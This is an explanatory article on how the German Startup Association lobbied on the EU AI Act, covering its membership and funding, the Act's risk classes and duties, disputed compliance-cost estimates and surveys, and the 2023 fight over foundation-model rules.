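# The German Startup Association (Startup-Verband) and the EU AI Act

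## The association and the law it lobbied on

The Startup-Verband (Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V.) is a Berlin association that has represented German startups in politics since 2012. It lobbies ministries and members of parliament on taxes, labour law, public contracts and EU legislation, and it publishes surveys of young companies. It has lobbied on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the EU. It has warned that the Act would burden young companies, and it wants Germany to apply it with as little bureaucracy as possible.

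The Startup-Verband, the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) and Allied for Startups are easily confused, but they are separate organisations, and a statement by one is not a statement by the others. The KI Bundesverband represents AI companies, while Allied for Startups is a coalition of startup associations that lobbies in Brussels. The Startup-Verband is a member of Allied for Startups, and in November 2026 it and the KI Bundesverband jointly gave awards to German AI companies. According to the Startup-Verband's *Digital-Gipfel* (2026), one of the jurors was Lena Weirauch, who is the Startup-Verband's spokeswoman in Hamburg and also sits on the KI Bundesverband's standing committee.

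### Members, leaders and money

In a leaflet for foreign partners, the Startup-Verband (2022) put its membership at 1,200, counting corporations and investors as well as startups. It reported 1,034 members to the German parliament's lobby register as of July 2024, of which 1,015 were companies or other organisations and 19 were individuals. Its register entry R002111, the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V.* (2026), still gave that count in August 2026. Membership may have fallen after 2022, or the leaflet may have rounded up. Either way, most German startups are not members, since founders started nearly 3,600 in 2025 alone, according to the Startup-Verband's *1 Jahr Bundesregierung* (2026).

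Christian Miele chaired the association during most of the negotiations on the AI Act. Verena Pausder replaced him on 5 December 2023 (Startup-Verband, *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023*), the same week that EU negotiators agreed on the text of the Act. She still holds the post. Members elected a new board for two years in November 2025 and confirmed her as chair (Müller, 2025, *Munich scaleup expertise for the Startup Association*). The managing director is Christoph Stresing.

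Nicole Büttner (Büttner-Thiel in some documents) was a deputy chair under both Miele and Pausder. She was also founder and chief executive of the AI company Merantix Momentum, so when she spoke about the Act, she was discussing a law that could regulate her own business. The liberal FDP presented her as its new secretary general in May 2025, in *Das neue Team will mit Inhalten überzeugen* (2025), and she left the association's board that November. The August 2026 register entry lists nine board members besides Pausder, none with the title of deputy chair.

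The association's lobbying budget is small but growing. It reported spending in the range of €140,001 to €150,000 for 2023 in the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V.* (2024), and €160,001 to €170,000 for 2024 in the Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband Deutsche Startups e.V.* (2025). For 2025 the range was €170,001 to €180,000, and lobbying took up the equivalent of 1.14 full-time posts. The AI Act accounts for only part of that, since the association lists 17 legislative projects, from maternity protection for the self-employed to the law on tax advisers. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so any spending in Brussels, where the EU wrote the Act, may be additional.

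Membership fees were the association's largest source of income in 2025, at €1.13 to €1.14 million, followed by business activities and public grants. The association reported no donations. Its only reported public grant above €10,000 was €80,001 to €90,000 from the economics ministry towards the Deutscher Startup Monitor 2025, the association's annual survey.

It is harder to establish whether large technology companies help fund the association, because the register gives totals and does not name members. Corporations can evidently join, and investors have their own membership category, as do universities and research institutes, according to the Startup-Verband's *Collaborate to Innovate*. Neither source shows whether any of the big American platform companies are members.

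The association's 2024 study of generative AI, *Startups und generative KI* (Hirschfeld, Gilde and colleagues, 2024), included survey questions on the AI Act and had Deutsche Telekom's startup incubator hubraum as its "partner and sponsor". In the foreword, Büttner and two Telekom managers jointly warned that the Act must not become an obstacle to innovation when authorities put it into practice. A large corporation with its own interests in AI therefore co-signed one of the association's main warnings about the law. Telekom's involvement is relevant when the association presents the survey results as the voice of startups, though it doesn't show that Telekom influenced them.

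### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. The same technique can be unregulated in a video game and heavily regulated in a hospital. The usual summary of the Act has four risk classes:

| Risk class | Examples | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools, outside medical and safety uses | Ban |
| High | AI in medical devices; software for hiring, credit scoring or exam grading | Legal, but only under strict duties |
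| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, most office software | Almost no duties |

Most of the argument about startups concerns the high-risk class. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside inspection, such as a medical device or a lift. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, which include hiring, education, access to essential services and policing. Systems on that list are exempt if they do only a narrow preparatory or procedural task, unless they profile people.

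A company's obligations depend on its role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its professional work.

Recruiting software makes a good example. Hirschfeld and colleagues quote a founder of Empion, a startup that uses AI to match applicants with employers. Hiring is on the Act's list, so software of this kind will normally be high-risk, and the startup that sells it is the provider. Before the first sale it has to:

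- set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the product's whole life,
- check its training data for gaps and bias,
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs,
- design the product so that a person can oversee it and step in,
- run a quality management system, and
- assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements (for hiring software the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector).

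The employer that buys the software is the deployer and has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs and inform the people affected. But an employer that puts its own name on the product or changes it substantially takes on the provider's duties. This is a concern for startups because many of them build on other companies' technology.

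General-purpose AI models are the main exception to the Act's approach of regulating AI by its use. These are large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that others can build on for many purposes (called foundation models in the 2023 debate). Their developers have to document the model, pass information on to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A startup that builds an application on someone else's model does not normally have these duties. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and in 2023 how to regulate them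 became one of the most disputed parts of the negotiations.

The Act also makes allowances for small firms. Startups get priority and generally free access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems with guidance from an authority. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and inspectors must scale their fees to company size. Firms with fewer than ten staff may run a simpler quality management system.

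Maximum fines also depend on company size. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A startup with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for such a breach. But the Act has no exemption by size, so a five-person company with a high-risk product has the same basic duties as a large corporation. The association's complaint about costs is based on this.

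The dates matter for the rest of the story, because the association's demands changed as the law moved along:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents the national governments, adopts its position |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue (the closed negotiation between the three institutions) begins |
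| December 2023 | The negotiators reach a political agreement |
| March to May 2024 | Parliament and Council approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties starting in stages |
| February 2025 | The bans start to apply |
| August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act |
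| May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the Omnibus, which delays the high-risk duties beyond their original start in August 2026 |

The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. But each state chooses the authorities that enforce it, which leaves national associations much to lobby about. The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, as the main supervisor. The Startup-Verband's stated aim, according to the Lobbyregister's *Harmonisierte und praxisorientierte Umsetzung des EU AI Act auf nationaler Ebene etablieren* (2026), is for the Act to be applied as leanly as possible and uniformly across Europe, with supervisors who are practical and friendly to innovation. It sent the government statements on this in March 2024 and October 2025.

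### The rest of the association's agenda

Most of what the association asks for has little to do with the AI Act. Its 2024 programme, *Innovationsagenda 2030*, includes chapters on the role of the state, climate technology and diversity. In June 2026 it followed up with *Unsere 10 Forderungen*, an appeal to the federal government. The ten demands include more computing capacity for AI, a moratorium on new burdens for business and looser dismissal protection for top earners.

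The association's first priority is usually capital. In its April 2026 review of the government's first year, it complained that venture capital investment was stagnating at a low level by international standards while the number of new startups had risen by 29 percent to a record. It wants pension funds and other institutional investors to put more money into young companies. The complaint about stagnation was soon out of date, because by October the Startup-Verband's *E-Paper Neue Gründerzeit* (2026) was reporting that €8 billion had already gone into startups in 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

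It also wants the state to buy from startups. An early government contract gives a startup revenue and a customer reference, which a subsidy does not. In its eight-point paper of September 2025, the Startup-Verband (2025) singled out AI, security and defence as fields where the state should act as an "anchor customer". In the April review, the association said the government was moving in the wrong direction. A February 2026 law tying federal contracts to collective wage agreements had created new hurdles, it said, while plans to simplify procurement for young companies were still unfinished.

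The association also cites public contracts in its case for digital sovereignty, by which it means less dependence on non-European technology. At the November 2026 awards, Stresing argued that anyone who wants digital sovereignty has to strengthen Europe's own companies, which he said need capital, contracts and rules that allow innovation. The Startup-Verband's *DSM 2026* (2026) summarises the association's annual survey, which 1,803 startups answered. The association listed dependence on the United States among the problems still open.

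The association's demand for a single European company form most resembles its position on the AI Act. A founder who expands across Europe today has to deal with 27 systems of company law. In a statement of 30 September 2025, the Startup-Verband (2025) called for one optional legal form, the "EU Inc", that would be identical everywhere. It insisted on a directly applicable regulation and rejected a directive, which member states would have to turn into national law, producing 27 versions again. The Commission proposed such a regulation in March 2026, and the association supports it despite finding parts of it too timid. The association thus asks for EU regulations when they replace national rules and has no objection to them in principle. Its demand for uniform enforcement of the AI Act follows the same logic.

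The April 2026 review covers seven policy areas: finance, public procurement, bureaucracy, the European single market, fair competition, talent, and spin-offs from research. The AI Act is not one of them, which suggests that the association found other issues more pressing. But the Act stayed on its list of lobbying projects, and the review measured the government against its coalition agreement.

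In the chapter on competition, the association demands stricter enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers". The association called the DMA "a sharp sword" and said that giving in to American pressure to soften it would sell out European values. It repeated the demand in a letter of 29 June 2026, *Stärkeres Engagement der Bundesregierung für die Durchsetzung des Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, written with associations for the liberal professions (BFB), brand manufacturers (Markenverband) and dentists (Bundeszahnärztekammer). According to Munich Startup, it had also joined other technology associations in warning against any weakening of the DMA or of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the responsibilities of online platforms.

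The association's *Barrieren für KI-Startups abbauen* (2026), listed in the Lobbyregister, proposes extending the DMA to cloud services and large language models and giving startups access to critical data that big technology companies hold.

The association does not oppose all digital regulation. Its positions depend on who bears the burden. The DMA binds companies that its members compete with or depend on, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties can fall on the members themselves. Its opposition to a digital tax fits this pattern too. The tax would target the same large platforms as the DMA, but the association argues that they would pass the cost on to German digital companies and consumers.

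## The compliance-cost argument and the surveys behind it

The Startup-Verband's central objection to the AI Act is that compliance weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one. The argument has four steps:

1. Many duties cost about the same whatever the company's size.
2. The same bill therefore takes a bigger share of a small company's money and working time.
3. Startups depend on speed and outside capital. Founders who spend months on compliance reach the market later, and investors who expect the delay may put their money elsewhere.
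4. Competitors in the United States and China don't have these costs at home, so they pull ahead.

The Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, so an American company that offers hiring software in Germany has the same duties as a German one. But the American company can grow in its home market first and deal with the Act once it can afford a legal department, while a German startup that wants to begin at home has to comply from the start.

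The importance of the compliance-cost argument depends on how much compliance costs and how many startups make high-risk products. The association's surveys mainly cover what founders expect from the Act, so the figures for both come from other organisations.

### The association's 2021 study

In December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the Act, the Startup-Verband published *Startups und Künstliche Intelligenz – Innovation trifft Verantwortung* ("innovation meets responsibility"). Its partners were the KI Bundesverband and hubraum, the Deutsche Telekom incubator that also sponsored the 2024 study. The responses were fairly favorable to regulation. *Study on AI startups in Germany*, a Telekom press release by Fulde, reports that 47 percent of AI startups agreed that European AI regulation could create trust and become a selling point, and that 81 percent thought developers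 must take ethical issues into account.

The KI Bundesverband's *Startups und Künstliche Intelligenz* made the cost argument only in outline. In its summary of the study, the KI Bundesverband wrote of "divided views on regulation" and named legal uncertainty and practical feasibility as major challenges. In her statement in the press release, Franziska Teubert, then the Startup-Verband's managing director, called for more capital and more women in AI but didn't mention the Act.

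The 2021 study also complicates the claim that regulation drives capital away. Investors were already putting ten times as much money per head into AI startups in the United States as in Germany. For startups in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), Hirschfeld and colleagues later put the ratio at twelve to one for 2020 to 2023. The Act entered into force only in August 2024. Some investors may have reacted to the proposal before then, but the Act can hardly explain most of the gap.

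### What compliance costs

The Commission had outside researchers estimate compliance costs for its 2021 impact assessment. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, put the first-year cost for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. *Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?*, a 2026 study by the Munich non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, still gives this range as the likely cost of a high-risk system.

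That is €4,320 to €6,380 per employee. If the total cost were the same for a ten-person firm, it would pay €21,600 to €31,900 per employee, five times as much. The average German startup has about 13 employees, according to the *Startup Report 2025* (2025), a survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. On the same assumption, it would pay roughly €16,600 to €24,500 per employee.

These are upper estimates, because some costs are lower for smaller companies. A small company has fewer people to train and fewer processes to document, and the Act's allowances for small firms (simplified documentation, lower inspection fees) should reduce costs further, though the appliedAI Institute for Europe regards the savings as unclear. The ten-person company in the example is just too large to qualify for the simpler quality management system under the original Act. Startups may also have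 to pay outside lawyers and consultants for work that companies with regulatory experience do themselves.

These costs are large compared with what startups have to spend. The Institute found that the median startup had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk class. A first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 would use up between 9 and 22 percent of that.

Founders' estimates are similar. In autumn 2022 the appliedAI initiative, the Institute's parent organisation, worked with the KI Bundesverband and other national AI organisations to survey 113 AI startups in six EU countries. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), 63 startups estimated what compliance would cost them. Half gave figures between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. A four-person French company said it couldn't estimate the cost and had nobody responsible for quality.

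An interview with a healthcare startup in the survey report illustrates the argument better than the averages do. The company was developing software to predict dangerous rises in brain pressure in intensive care. Under existing medical device law, it already expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 for certification and to wait about a year for its assessment to begin. It couldn't say what the AI Act would add. It was seriously considering giving up high-risk work and concentrating on its other business, AI for music. Much of the burden came from the older medical device law, but the startup has to comply with both.

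Nobody can yet check these estimates against actual compliance costs, because under the Digital Omnibus the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The dispute over €31 billion

A much larger figure came from Mueller (2021), who calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to what Tech Monitor called a "pro-industry US think tank". In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson called the Center a US lobbyist, but they also criticised the Commission's own cost analysis.

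Mueller also estimated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits. The figure appears in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report.

Mueller had based his numbers on the Commission's background study. Three of the researchers behind it, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS. By their reconstruction, he had taken their estimate that compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system and applied it to all AI investment in Europe. But the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which they had assumed to be 10 percent of the total. That correction alone cuts his €31 billion to about €3 billion. The full 17 percent also applies only to a company that meets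 none of the requirements yet, and most companies already test, for example, whether their systems are accurate.

They also rejected Mueller's claim that the Act treats about a third of the economy as high-risk. In education, for instance, the proposal covered only software that assesses students or decides who gets a place.

The CEPS researchers were less convincing on the €400,000. They had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper setup estimate plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400, almost exactly Mueller's number. They objected that a company pays this only if it has no such system yet, and that later products can share the system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff similarly said they had left quality management out of the impact assessment because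 most companies making AI systems already had it.

That may be true of established manufacturers, but it is much less likely to be true of a two-year-old software company. So Mueller was wrong about the economy as a whole, by roughly a factor of ten on the CEPS assumptions, but his figure for one company is a plausible worst case for a startup that begins from nothing. He was wrong to present that figure as what a "typical" small or mid-sized firm would face. On the larger question, he was right that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk."

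### The 2024 survey

The Startup-Verband's study of generative AI was much more critical of the Act than its 2021 study. Hirschfeld and colleagues surveyed 306 startups in January and February 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act but before Parliament approved the text. Among the 19 percent that had generative AI in their product, 61 percent expected more bureaucracy for their own company and 47 percent expected to lose speed and capacity to innovate. Only half said they knew the contents of the Act well.

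The study's list of key findings contains a starker contrast: 33 percent of the generative AI startups called the Act an obstacle to innovation, while 7 percent credited it with building trust. But those figures count only founders who "fully agree". The picture changes when plain "agree" is added:

| "The AI Act ..." | Fully agree | Fully agree or agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hampers innovation in Europe | 33% | 61% |
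| is a competitive disadvantage | 29% | 54% |
| creates legal certainty | 8% | 49% |
| builds trust in society | 7% | 48% |

The gap between obstacle and trust falls from 26 points to 13. The right-hand column gives the most likely reading of the study's chart, which shows startups with and without a generative AI focus side by side. If the "agree" values for the two groups are the other way round, the result is 68 percent for obstacle and 45 percent for trust, a gap of 23 points. On either reading, nearly half of these founders thought the Act would build trust, which is not apparent from the 7 percent in the key findings. Some founders must have agreed with both statements, since the two shares add up to more than 100 percent.

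This also affects the comparison with 2021. If that year's figure of 47 percent included both degrees of agreement, belief in trust hardly changed, although the headline figure fell to 7 percent. Even this comparison is rough because the questions were not identical.

The sample is a bigger problem. Nineteen percent of 306 is about 58 companies, so the 7 percent are four founders and the 33 percent are nineteen. Even if a sample of that size were random, the 61 percent figure for founders who expected more bureaucracy would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The study doesn't explain how the association recruited the companies. If it recruited through its own network, founders who care about its political work are probably overrepresented.

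Two of the statements were favourable and two were critical, but people tend to agree with survey statements, which may have inflated all four results. The 61 percent result on bureaucracy also provides no evidence of how high the costs are. Almost any new law creates some paperwork, and a founder who expected to spend an hour a month on it could give the same answer as one who expected to hire a compliance officer.

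Telekom's sponsorship probably matters less than these points. The same incubator backed the 2021 study, which had milder results, so sponsorship alone doesn't explain the harsher results well.

Fewer than half of the generative AI startups in the study named uncertainty about regulation as one of their biggest challenges. More than half named the pace of technological competition, and more than half named access to infrastructure and its cost. In their conclusions, Hirschfeld and colleagues asked politicians to concentrate regulation on competition problems and high-risk fields, not to abandon it. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a complaint about costs, because the high-risk duties are the expensive ones.

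### How many startups are high-risk

The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. In the *AI Act Impact Survey*, startups classified their own main product against a draft of the law, and between 33 and 50 percent of these products were high-risk. The survey's summary also warns that 16 percent of the startups were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, but the main text gives about 12 percent for that answer. In the main text, 16 percent is the share who expected the Act to *help* their business.

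The appliedAI Institute for Europe used a better method in 2026. Its researchers collected 2,451 applications from the websites of 628 German AI startups. They used a vote among five language models to assign each application a risk class, and two human reviewers checked the results. They then put each startup in the class of its riskiest application.

| Class | Startups | Share of the 559 classified |
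| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Minimal risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Unclear | 69 | – |

The high-risk share of all 628 startups would be 22.6 percent if none of the 69 unclear ones were high-risk and 33.6 percent if all of them were.

The Institute concluded that the Commission's estimate doesn't hold for German AI startups. The data don't establish this, because the Commission was counting applications and the Institute was counting companies. The startups had about four applications each. If every high-risk startup had only one high-risk application, 6 or 7 percent of all applications would be high-risk, well within the Commission's range. If all of the high-risk startups' applications were high-risk, the share would be about 25 percent. The published results don't show where the actual share falls between these figures.

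Counting companies is right for the association's argument, though, because a startup with one high-risk product has to set up the whole compliance system, even if its other products are harmless.

The 25 percent figure could still be too high. The reviewers ignored the exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply it. They also saw the models' classifications before giving their own, which may have swayed them, although they moved 55 of the 197 startups the models had classed as high-risk to a lower category. The figure could also be too low, because startup websites are marketing, and a vague description can hide a high-risk use as easily as suggest one.

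The high-risk startups cluster in healthcare, transport and human resources. Generative AI startups, whose complaints the Startup-Verband highlighted in 2024, are much less exposed. Only 14 of 111 are in the high-risk class, which has the most expensive duties, and most of the rest have only transparency duties. The compliance-cost argument is therefore much stronger for a startup that makes diagnostic software than for one that makes a marketing chatbot.

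### Bitkom's surveys and the question of capital

Founders have nevertheless become more sceptical. Bitkom asked startups about the Act in 2024 and again in spring 2025, when it surveyed 152 technology startups for *Startups setzen voll auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The Bitkom results for 2024 were lower on every comparable question:

| Startups agreeing that ... | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
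| excessive regulation is why leading AI isn't developed in the EU | 56% | 63% |
| the Act puts their own startup at a competitive disadvantage | 33% | 43% |
| the Act will restrict their own use or development of AI | 25% | 45% |

Bitkom is also a lobby group, and it describes the 2025 survey as not representative. The question about leading AI presupposed that regulation is excessive, and its wording changed slightly between the two years. Even so, the jump from 25 to 45 percent is large enough to take seriously. It isn't obviously an overreaction either, because about half of the startups in the appliedAI classification have at least some duties under the Act.

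When Bitkom asked what held startups back from using AI, data protection came first at 33 percent, followed by legal uncertainty, such as over the AI Act, at 27 percent. Lack of money and lack of staff ranked lower. About a quarter saw no obstacles.

The evidence that the Act deters investors is weak. In the 2022 appliedAI survey, 73 percent of the venture capital firms expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive, but only about 15 firms took part. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 74 percent of startups said they had noticed that companies with AI in their products found funding more easily. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no sign that investors avoided high-risk startups, which had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for minimal-risk ones. But those funding figures date from July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force, so they can't show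 how investors will behave once the high-risk duties apply.

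## The 2023 fight over foundation-model rules

The high-risk duties apply to AI that companies sell or use for a particular purpose. In 2023 the EU institutions fought over whether companies that train foundation models should also have duties, regardless of how customers use the models. Lobbyists on both sides cited the interests of small companies. Both had a point, because a few European startups train foundation models, while many more build products on models from OpenAI and others.

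The Startup-Verband played only a small documented part in this fight. Its chairman signed one open letter. Most of the arguments on behalf of startups came from Allied for Startups, the KI Bundesverband and DigitalEurope, a Brussels association of the digital industry.

### From Parliament's text to the deadlock

The Council's position of December 2022 extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to decide how they would apply. ChatGPT had just come out, and members of the European Parliament wanted to go further. Their text of June 2023 introduced the term "foundation model" and, in Article 28b, imposed duties on all developers of such models, regardless of size.

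Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote in *Byte by byte* (2023) that developers would have had to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had duties on data quality, energy use and documentation. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

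At the trilogue meeting of 24 October, Parliament's negotiators gave up the idea of the same duties for all developers. The two-tier plan that replaced it, as described by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), would require every developer to document what its model can and can't do and show that it complies with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Spain, which held the Council presidency, put the plan into a draft on 5 November.

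The plan collapsed a few days later, when Germany, France and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models in a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. Taylor Wessing dates this to 9 November, while Jascha Bareis's Verfassungsblog article *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November. The three governments then published a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without sanctions.

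Taylor Wessing and Bareis both attribute the U-turn to pressure from Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral AI in Paris, the two best-known European developers of language models. Aleph Alpha's representatives met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The company argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, and the German government adopted that position.

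The two companies resisted the two-tier plan even though the upper tier would mainly have burdened their American competitors. One estimate put about ten developers in that tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. But the lower tier still had duties, and the copyright rules in particular worried European developers. A company that hoped to catch up with OpenAI presumably expected to reach the upper tier one day.

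### The December agreement and the computing threshold

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the two tiers but weakened the duties, and this became the new basis for the talks. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours. The final Act lies between Parliament's text and the three governments' paper:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Germany, France and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
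| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every model developer | Duties on risks, data, energy and documentation | Transparency under a code of conduct | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Developers of the most powerful models | Same duties | Same code | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Enforcement | Fines | No sanctions at first | Fines |

The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 training operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts:

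training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, every parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

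6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

or 63 percent of the threshold. Its developer has only the basic duties. Doubling both the parameters and the training text would quadruple the total to about 2.5 × 10^25, well above the line.

A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the upper level on other grounds, such as the number of business users. In March 2024 only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

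The KI Bundesverband welcomed the deal but criticised this part, arguing in its statement *EU AI Act* (2023) that computing power is a poor measure of risk when models are getting smaller, and that the vague additional criteria leave developers uncertain. The first objection is a good one, because small models can be dangerous and large ones can be mediocre. For most startups, though, a computing threshold is practical because training runs of this size cost millions of euros, so nobody exceeds it by accident.

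### What the Startup-Verband did

Christian Miele signed the open letter *Artificial Intelligence* as chairman of the "German Startups Association" soon after Parliament's vote in June 2023. The other signatories included the heads of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, the three founders of Mistral, the director of the French startup association France Digitale, and the chairman and chief executive of the KI Bundesverband. Aleph Alpha is not on the list. Verena Pausder, who later succeeded Miele, signed as a member of the family that owns the company Delius, not for the association.

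The signatories argued that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use. They predicted that companies developing or using these models would face disproportionate costs and liability risks, some would move abroad, investors would withdraw, and Europe's productivity would fall behind America's. They accepted that generative AI needs rules, but wanted the law to contain only broad principles, which an EU-level expert body would turn into requirements and keep adapting.

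They gave no cost estimate. Their alternative also fits badly with the complaint about legal uncertainty, because a founder can't plan around requirements that an expert body has yet to write and may keep changing.

The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, says the rules will "with great probability" drive companies and capital away, while the English one says only that they "could". The English version is firmer on safety. It describes safety tests and labels for AI-generated content as requirements "that must be enforced", while the German one calls them essential aspects that must of course be examined. The same names appear under both versions, so it's unclear which one Miele had in mind.

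There is little evidence that the association did more. It did not sign DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which 33 digital industry associations signed on 23 November. The only German signatories were Bitkom and the electrical industry association ZVEI.

Allied for Startups published statements on the subject in June and October 2023. On 10 December, it complained in a third, *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), that the deal would raise startups' compliance costs. The Startup-Verband belongs to that coalition today, but none of the three statements lists the members behind it, and it is unclear whether the association had joined by then. It is also unclear whether the association was behind two joint statements by European startup and AI associations, Adigital's *European startup and AI associations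 call for an AI Act* (2023) from March and France Digitale's *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023) from June. The Startup-Verband did work with France Digitale and the European Startup Network on an AI declaration, *Deutsch-Französische Vision für Europas KI-Führerschaft* (2025), but it dates from February 2025, long after the dispute.

The association's AI Act entry in the Lobbyregister concerns how Germany applies the law. It is weak evidence about the association's lobbying in 2023, because lobbyists have only had to list individual projects in the register since March 2024.

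### Model developers against startups that use models

The open letter treated companies that develop models and companies that use them as having the same interests, although these can conflict. For example, a startup that builds hiring software on an OpenAI model has to check for bias, but only OpenAI knows what data the model was trained on. If the law places no duties on OpenAI, the startup still has all of its own and must rely on OpenAI to share that information voluntarily.

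The KI Bundesverband, which has members on both sides, printed both views in its July 2023 position paper, *Towards the finish line*. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, objected that Article 28b moved responsibility to the wrong company. He argued that a developer can't reduce risks or prevent unlawful content without knowing what customers will use the model for. Sina Youn of super.AI, a startup that extracts data from documents, said her company used GPT-4 and had to hope that OpenAI would meet its obligations on time. She asked whether super.AI could keep using a model if it suspected that OpenAI had not complied, and who would then be liable.

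Andrulis was right about risks that depend on use. The same model can be harmless in a marketing tool and discriminatory in a hiring tool, and its developer can't test for every case. His objection is much weaker for facts that only the developer has, such as where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. Youn feared that the Act would put startups like hers at a disadvantage, and she wasn't asking for stricter rules either. But dropping the developer's duties would not have made her less dependent on OpenAI.

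In 2023, Stanford researchers compared foundation models with Parliament's draft and found that developers rarely disclosed enough about data, computing power and deployment, Corporate Europe Observatory reported. The finding casts doubt on whether developers would have supplied this information voluntarily.

Allied for Startups mostly passed over this problem. In *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups*, its October statement, it gave three reasons against any rules for general-purpose AI:

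1. A model has no fixed purpose, so rules for models contradict a law based on the risk of each use and leave startups unsure where they stand.
2. The burden would keep startups out of the market and discourage others from developing models that startups could use.
3. Copyright duties would duplicate existing law.

The second reason does connect the two groups, since startups that rely on other firms' models lose out if fewer models reach the market. This argument would be stronger if the rules were burdensome enough to stop developers from offering models in Europe. To support it, Allied for Startups cited the 2022 appliedAI survey, in which 45 percent of startups considered their AI system general-purpose. That is about 50 of the 113 companies surveyed, and it is unlikely that so many were training foundation models. Most would have had no duties under a law aimed at model developers.

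DigitalEurope acknowledged that companies need to share information but wanted them to settle the details among themselves. That works better for a large company like Siemens than for a ten-person startup negotiating with OpenAI. DigitalEurope also cited a compliance cost of "well over €300,000" for a company with 50 employees. But that figure, from the Commission's background study, is for a high-risk product and doesn't measure the cost of model rules.

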